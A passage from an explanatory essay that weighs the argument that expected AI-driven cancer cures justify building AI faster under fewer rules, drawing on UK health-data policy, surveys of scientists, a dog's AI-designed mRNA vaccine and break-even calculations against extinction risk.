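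Cassidy's worry about cancer is plausible, because companies use much of the same knowledge and equipment for both kinds of vaccine, and investors notice when a government turns against a technology. The success in melanoma shows that the field survived the cut. Still, the administration pulled back from mRNA while it raced to lead in AI. Eight weeks after the cut, Trump put a commission chaired by Kennedy in charge of the childhood cancer order.

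### The British plan and the NHS

The British government announced its AI strategy on 13 January 2025, eight days before the Stargate launch. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan for ministers. It made 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and regulation, and the government said it would take all of them forward.

Health featured prominently in the announcement. The government's press release said hospitals were already using AI to diagnose breast cancer faster, to judge the pain of patients who cannot speak and to discharge people sooner. These claims about existing tools were easier to check than a prediction of cures. But they also helped to promote a programme that went well beyond hospitals. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in the same release that Britain had to "win the global race", and the programme included special zones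 where data centres would get faster planning approval. In his speech that day, he promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it".

Two of Clifford's proposals are especially relevant to the cure argument. The first was a National Data Library that would let researchers and companies use valuable public data, starting with at least five major datasets. NHS records are an obvious attraction because they cover nearly the whole population from birth to death. The second was that all British regulators, many of which already have a legal duty to consider economic growth, should publish each year what they had done to enable growth through AI. He suggested that, if this did not work, the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products even where a sector's normal rules would prevent them.

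Ministers have since acted on both ideas. In April 2025 Starmer announced a Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The service is meant to let approved researchers apply for NHS data in one secure place, instead of dealing with many separate organisations as they do now. He also promised to cut the set-up time for clinical trials from more than 250 days to 150. This health programme addresses a delay that better AI models could not remove by themselves.

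The second idea led to the AI Growth Lab, which Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, proposed in October 2025. Companies would test AI products in supervised sandboxes where the government had temporarily suspended or changed particular rules. The government suggested starting with healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing. In its headline, it said the scheme could "slash NHS waiting times" and speed up planning approvals.

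Of these British policies, the Growth Lab comes closest to the cure argument, because the prospect of shorter hospital queues helps to justify a power to relax rules for lawyers, vehicles and factory robots as well. As a safeguard, Kendall said supervisors could stop a trial that posed an unacceptable risk. She also promised quicker care, a smaller claim than Ellison's and one the NHS could test within months. Success in hospitals would not necessarily justify looser rules in the other sectors, since a badly designed robot can hurt people in ways that hospital software cannot.

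The NHS already has a programme much closer to what Ellison described. The Cancer Vaccine Launch Pad helps hospitals find patients who may be suitable for cancer-vaccine trials and refers them to a hospital running one. The previous, Conservative government prepared for it with a 2023 agreement with BioNTech, which aimed to provide personal cancer treatments to up to 10,000 patients by 2030. Hospitals have to get patients' consent and send tumour samples for testing under the ordinary rules for clinical trials.

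The launch pad's first trial, run by BioNTech in colorectal cancer, was unsuccessful, but it gave patients early access to an experimental treatment. The NHS did not need looser AI regulation to provide that access, and looser regulation would not have changed the trial's result.

### Ellison, Blair and NHS data

Ellison also joined the British debate about health data. In Dubai in February 2025, he called for unified national data in a conversation with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister. Ellison said that the NHS had an "incredible amount of population data" but that the data was too fragmented for AI models to use easily.

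Blair runs the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises governments and has long promoted digital records and AI in public services. Ellison is its largest known donor. A September 2025 investigation by the New Statesman and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports found that his foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. Former employees told the reporters that the institute had become too close to Oracle and had promoted the company's technology to governments. The institute replied that it was separate from Oracle and did not push its products, and it defended their joint work in poorer countries.

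The money creates a conflict of interest, because the institute advises governments that might buy Oracle's products, but it does not prove that Ellison bought the institute's opinions. Blair supported large national computer systems as prime minister, including a costly attempt to digitise NHS records, long before these donations, and a donor may choose an organisation because it already agrees with him.

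The case for linking health data is strong regardless of who makes it. During the pandemic, researchers in the British RECOVERY trial used NHS records to follow thousands of patients cheaply, and found within months that a common steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths from covid. But linking data does not require the single platform that Ellison described. OpenSAFELY, a system that Oxford researchers and their partners built in 2020, lets approved scientists analyse the records of most people in England without moving them from the companies that store them for family doctors. The scientists send in code and receive only summary results.

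## Whether expected cures justify building AI faster with fewer rules

Governments usually mention cures alongside jobs or competition with China. Fuller versions of the cure argument come from people who build AI or study its long-term effects. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that disputes the argument, states it about as strongly as anyone: if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, then anyone who slows it down "is essentially letting people die". The argument has four premises:

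1. AI will bring cures much sooner than people would find them without it.
2. The AI that does this will be the general, frontier kind, meaning the most capable models, which companies train in data centres like Stargate's.
3. The rules or delays in dispute would hold those cures back.
4. The lives saved outweigh the added risk of moving faster.

The conclusion depends on all four, but most supporters defend only one or two. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Altman saying in September 2025 that "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Ten gigawatts is the capacity OpenAI planned for Stargate. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has asked the American government to streamline how it tests and approves treatments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress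 into five to ten. By 2026 he was warning that talk of curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that AI companies had not yet delivered.

### How much sooner cures might come

AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* found no similar acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but checking a prediction about a protein requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

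The best data on this comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one.

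These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Some of the time saved goes on checking the AI's output. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that this "verification tax" was larger than he had expected. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, and the share was highest in health and life sciences.

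A growing backlog doesn't mean discovery has stalled. A laboratory with time for 20 experiments does better with 200 good ideas than with 50, if it can tell which are best. The survey didn't measure the quality of the ideas, though, and about half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study covered academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and more than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing.

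Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. Suppose that finding it and testing it in the laboratory takes another four. If AI eliminated those four years, patients would still have to wait for the later stages, so they would get the drug about a third sooner. That would be valuable, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

AI could do more good by finding drugs that work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI helped two in ten succeed instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter. This is the most convincing route to faster cures, but it requires AI to predict what will happen in patients, which it can't do without data from patients.

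AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a large public archive of structures that scientists had measured over decades. Transformer points out that cancer researchers have no equivalent archive, and that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave $40 million to a cancer centre at the University of North Carolina to help fill one such gap. According to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026), the centre will use the data to train AI to choose better targets for personal cancer vaccines. It will also compare several vaccine formulations in patients with an aggressive form of breast cancer and share the results with scientists everywhere. Jacob Trefethen of the foundation said researchers lacked this data "at the scale they need".

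Although its own company makes some of the world's best AI models, the foundation still has to pay for laboratory work and trials because no model can supply the missing measurements. Those measurements could make a real difference, since most of the neoantigens in today's vaccines produce no measurable response. The $40 million grant is also small by the AI industry's standards, at less than a hundredth of one per cent of Stargate's planned budget.

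### General models and specialised tools

Even if AI brings cures sooner, those cures may not require frontier models. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that tools built for specific problems already help with drug discovery, toxicity prediction and clinical trials. One of her main examples is AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on a single, well-defined problem. She thinks poor data, the complexity of biology and badly designed incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. Javorsky is a doctor who works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

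Javorsky compares the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute in 2025 with the $540 billion that she expected private investors to spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026. Those investors would not otherwise have given all that money to cancer research, but the comparison shows that a large increase in research funding would cost little next to spending on AI. She argues less convincingly that more intelligence would not help much, because medical knowledge has grown exponentially while drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. Drug approvals have risen since the 2000s, and a growing number of publications is not the same as a greater ability to solve problems.

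General models have also started to do specialised work themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets, an early step in making some drugs. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. The task has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. Such a protein is still a long way from being a medicine, but the result makes it hard to maintain, as Ricks did in March, that general models are not much good at biology.

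Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general AI models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field, with little overlap. A general model can also make specialised tools easier for non-experts to use.

This still doesn't show that companies must build the next frontier model quickly. The Claude models that designed the proteins already existed, and laboratories could spend years using them. A more capable model might find treatments that today's models would miss, which is a good reason to want one eventually. How much patients would gain from having it a year earlier depends on how quickly laboratories and trials could test the treatments it proposed.

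### Which rules would delay a vaccine

People who complain that regulation holds back cures may have very different rules in mind. Faster permits for data centres would give AI companies more computing power sooner, which could bring forward the next general model and perhaps eventually a new treatment. But they would have little effect on personal cancer vaccines today, because the British vaccine project started with a modest grant of time on a public supercomputer.

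AI safety rules apply to the models themselves. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. If such tests took a month, the limit under Trump's voluntary scheme, they would add little to the seven or eight years a drug spends in development. Scientists could keep using existing models during the tests.

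Some safety rules could hinder medical research more than others. A ban on training more powerful models would postpone any cure that depended on them. Safeguards against biological weapons might also stop a model from answering a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions about viruses or toxins. Companies can reduce this problem by giving verified laboratories fuller access, though small research groups may find it harder to qualify.

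Privacy law can slow research that links patients' genes to their medical records, and Ellison called for unified health data partly because of such obstacles. But looser privacy rules would not have produced the data the OpenAI Foundation is paying for, because nobody has collected it yet. Where records exist, systems like OpenSAFELY let scientists analyse them without handing them to a company.

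Drug-trial rules have the most direct effect on when patients get a vaccine. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before allowing AI simulations to replace some animal tests, or existing data to replace part of a comparison group. He also wants them to accept reliable early signs that a treatment works. Transformer cites an objection from Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development. She says that a drug with a better chance of working is no faster to prove, because doctors must still wait to see whether patients relapse or die. She would prefer more and faster early trials in people.

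They are both partly right, because a more effective drug needs a smaller trial but not necessarily a much shorter one. For a trial with two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of relapses or deaths that researchers need is about 42 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. That is about 140 for the melanoma trial's hazard ratio of 0.58, but only 29 for a much more effective treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.30. Researchers would still have to wait for those 29 relapses or deaths, and in the melanoma trial the vaccine made no visible difference for the first six months.

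Amodei is one of the best-known believers in AI cures, and he wants both faster drug approval and binding rules for frontier AI. He sees no contradiction because he thinks regulators are more likely to be too slow with new medicines and too lax with AI. His company, Anthropic, could afford the required tests more easily than a small competitor could, so he is not a neutral judge of them. Still, his position shows that someone can expect enormous medical benefits from AI without wanting fewer rules for it.

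### Rosie's vaccine

In March 2026 many people took the story of an Australian dog as proof that regulators were blocking cures. The dog, Rosie, belonged to Paul Conyngham, an AI entrepreneur in Sydney, and had a life-threatening skin cancer that surgery and chemotherapy had failed to control. According to POZ (2026), an American health magazine, he asked ChatGPT for advice and paid the University of New South Wales $3,000 to sequence Rosie's DNA. He used AlphaFold to study a protein that drives this cancer. Later he worked with scientists at the university on a personal mRNA vaccine, using Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the final design. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025, and a tumour the size of a tennis ball shrank by half.

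Conyngham said the "red tape was actually harder than the vaccine creation". He had spent two hours every night for three months on a 100-page application for ethics approval. *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, asked why bioethicists should be involved at all when the patient was a dog. Martin Smith, the scientist whose centre did the sequencing, wondered why doctors were not offering such a vaccine to everyone with cancer if a dog could have one, and the article endorsed his question.

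Other scientists gave the critics some support. Davis reports in *AI-designed mRNA vaccine successfully treats dog's cancer; regulatory hurdles hinder human applications* that they warned outdated rules were stopping Australia from making the most of AI in human cancer care. Pall Thordarson, whose institute made the vaccine, said it showed that personalised medicine could be effective and quick. But he said the field was "still at the frontier" and that a popular account of the case had missed some nuances.

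Rosie also received an immunotherapy drug similar to Keytruda, so nobody can tell from one dog how much the vaccine contributed. Another large tumour did not respond, and Conyngham said he was "under no illusion that this is a cure".

Smith's question also has a fairly simple answer. Researchers were already giving such vaccines to people, including hundreds in the melanoma trial, but had not offered them to everyone because they did not yet know how well the vaccines worked, or for which cancers. Cost was another obstacle. POZ cites an estimate of $100,000 per person, whereas Rosie's vaccine depended on scientists who donated their time and resources.

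Rules on animal experiments slowed Conyngham down until a professor at the University of Queensland, who already had approval to test immunotherapy in dogs, agreed to give the injection. No AI law delayed him, and he used models that were already available. Before he turned to a vaccine, he also lost time because a drug company refused to supply a treatment he wanted to try.

Rosie died in August 2026. Her next vaccine could not be ready in time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026). Conyngham has since founded a company, Gamgee, to develop cancer vaccines for dogs, with $4 million from investors. Three months of paperwork is a serious delay for an animal with months to live, and a simpler process for dying pets seems reasonable. But the problem at the end was slow production, so Rosie's case supports Ellison's wish for faster manufacturing more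 than it supports looser rules for AI.

### Lives saved and added risk

Suppose faster AI development brought a cure forward by one year, and the cure prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 10 million annual cancer deaths. That would save about 1 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 0.012% chance (about 1 in 8,200) of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average. If moving faster added more risk than that, it would on average cause more deaths than it prevented.

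Under the more optimistic assumption that AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths from every cause in a year, the break-even risk would rise to about 0.7%, or 1 in 137. Bringing the benefits forward by ten years instead of one would multiply both break-even risks by ten.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has called it less likely than extinction from an asteroid. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Only a minority of those invited took part, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2024 that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky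 and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

These figures are for the total risk, but the calculation should include only the risk added by moving faster. Someone who puts the total at 5% might think an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or half a percentage point. That equals 41 million expected deaths, far more than the 1 million lives in the cautious example but fewer than the 60 million in the optimistic one. Someone who thinks the extra year wouldn't reduce the risk should accept the faster schedule even if the total risk is high. The extra year might even increase the risk if careful companies slowed down while reckless ones caught up.

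The calculation also counts every death equally. Most people who die of cancer are old, while extinction would kill children too. If each cancer patient gained ten years and the average person alive today has about 40 left, the break-even risk in the cautious example falls from 0.012% to 0.003%. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which many philosophers consider the greatest loss. Counting them would lower the acceptable risk much further. But AI might also bring wealth, protect against other disasters or slow ageing, and counting those benefits would raise the acceptable risk.

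Slower ageing is central to the best-known recent defence of taking the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped draw attention to the dangers of AI, now compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom 2026). The paper considers only people alive now, all of whom will eventually die without some medical breakthrough. If superintelligence gave survivors 1,400 years instead of 40, it would raise average life expectancy even with a 97% chance of catastrophe, because 3% of 1,400 is 42.

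Bostrom also uses more complicated models, which allow for progress in safety and for the possibility that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. With these he still finds that high risks are often worth taking, though he does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online opens with a warning that he has set aside the aim of minimising extinction risk, along with other important factors. His conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations and on expecting AI to extend life by centuries, far longer than a cancer vaccine would, however quickly it was made.

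The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Some people who badly need better medicine would also rather wait. Transformer quotes Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley with a genetic mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would accept a later cure, even if the delay meant losing her fertility, so that the world could approach AI more carefully.

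Bostrom argues that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Competing companies would find it hard to pause voluntarily, since whoever stopped first could lose the market. Governments might therefore have to require the pause, which would be a new rule for AI even under Bostrom's largely favourable view of speed.
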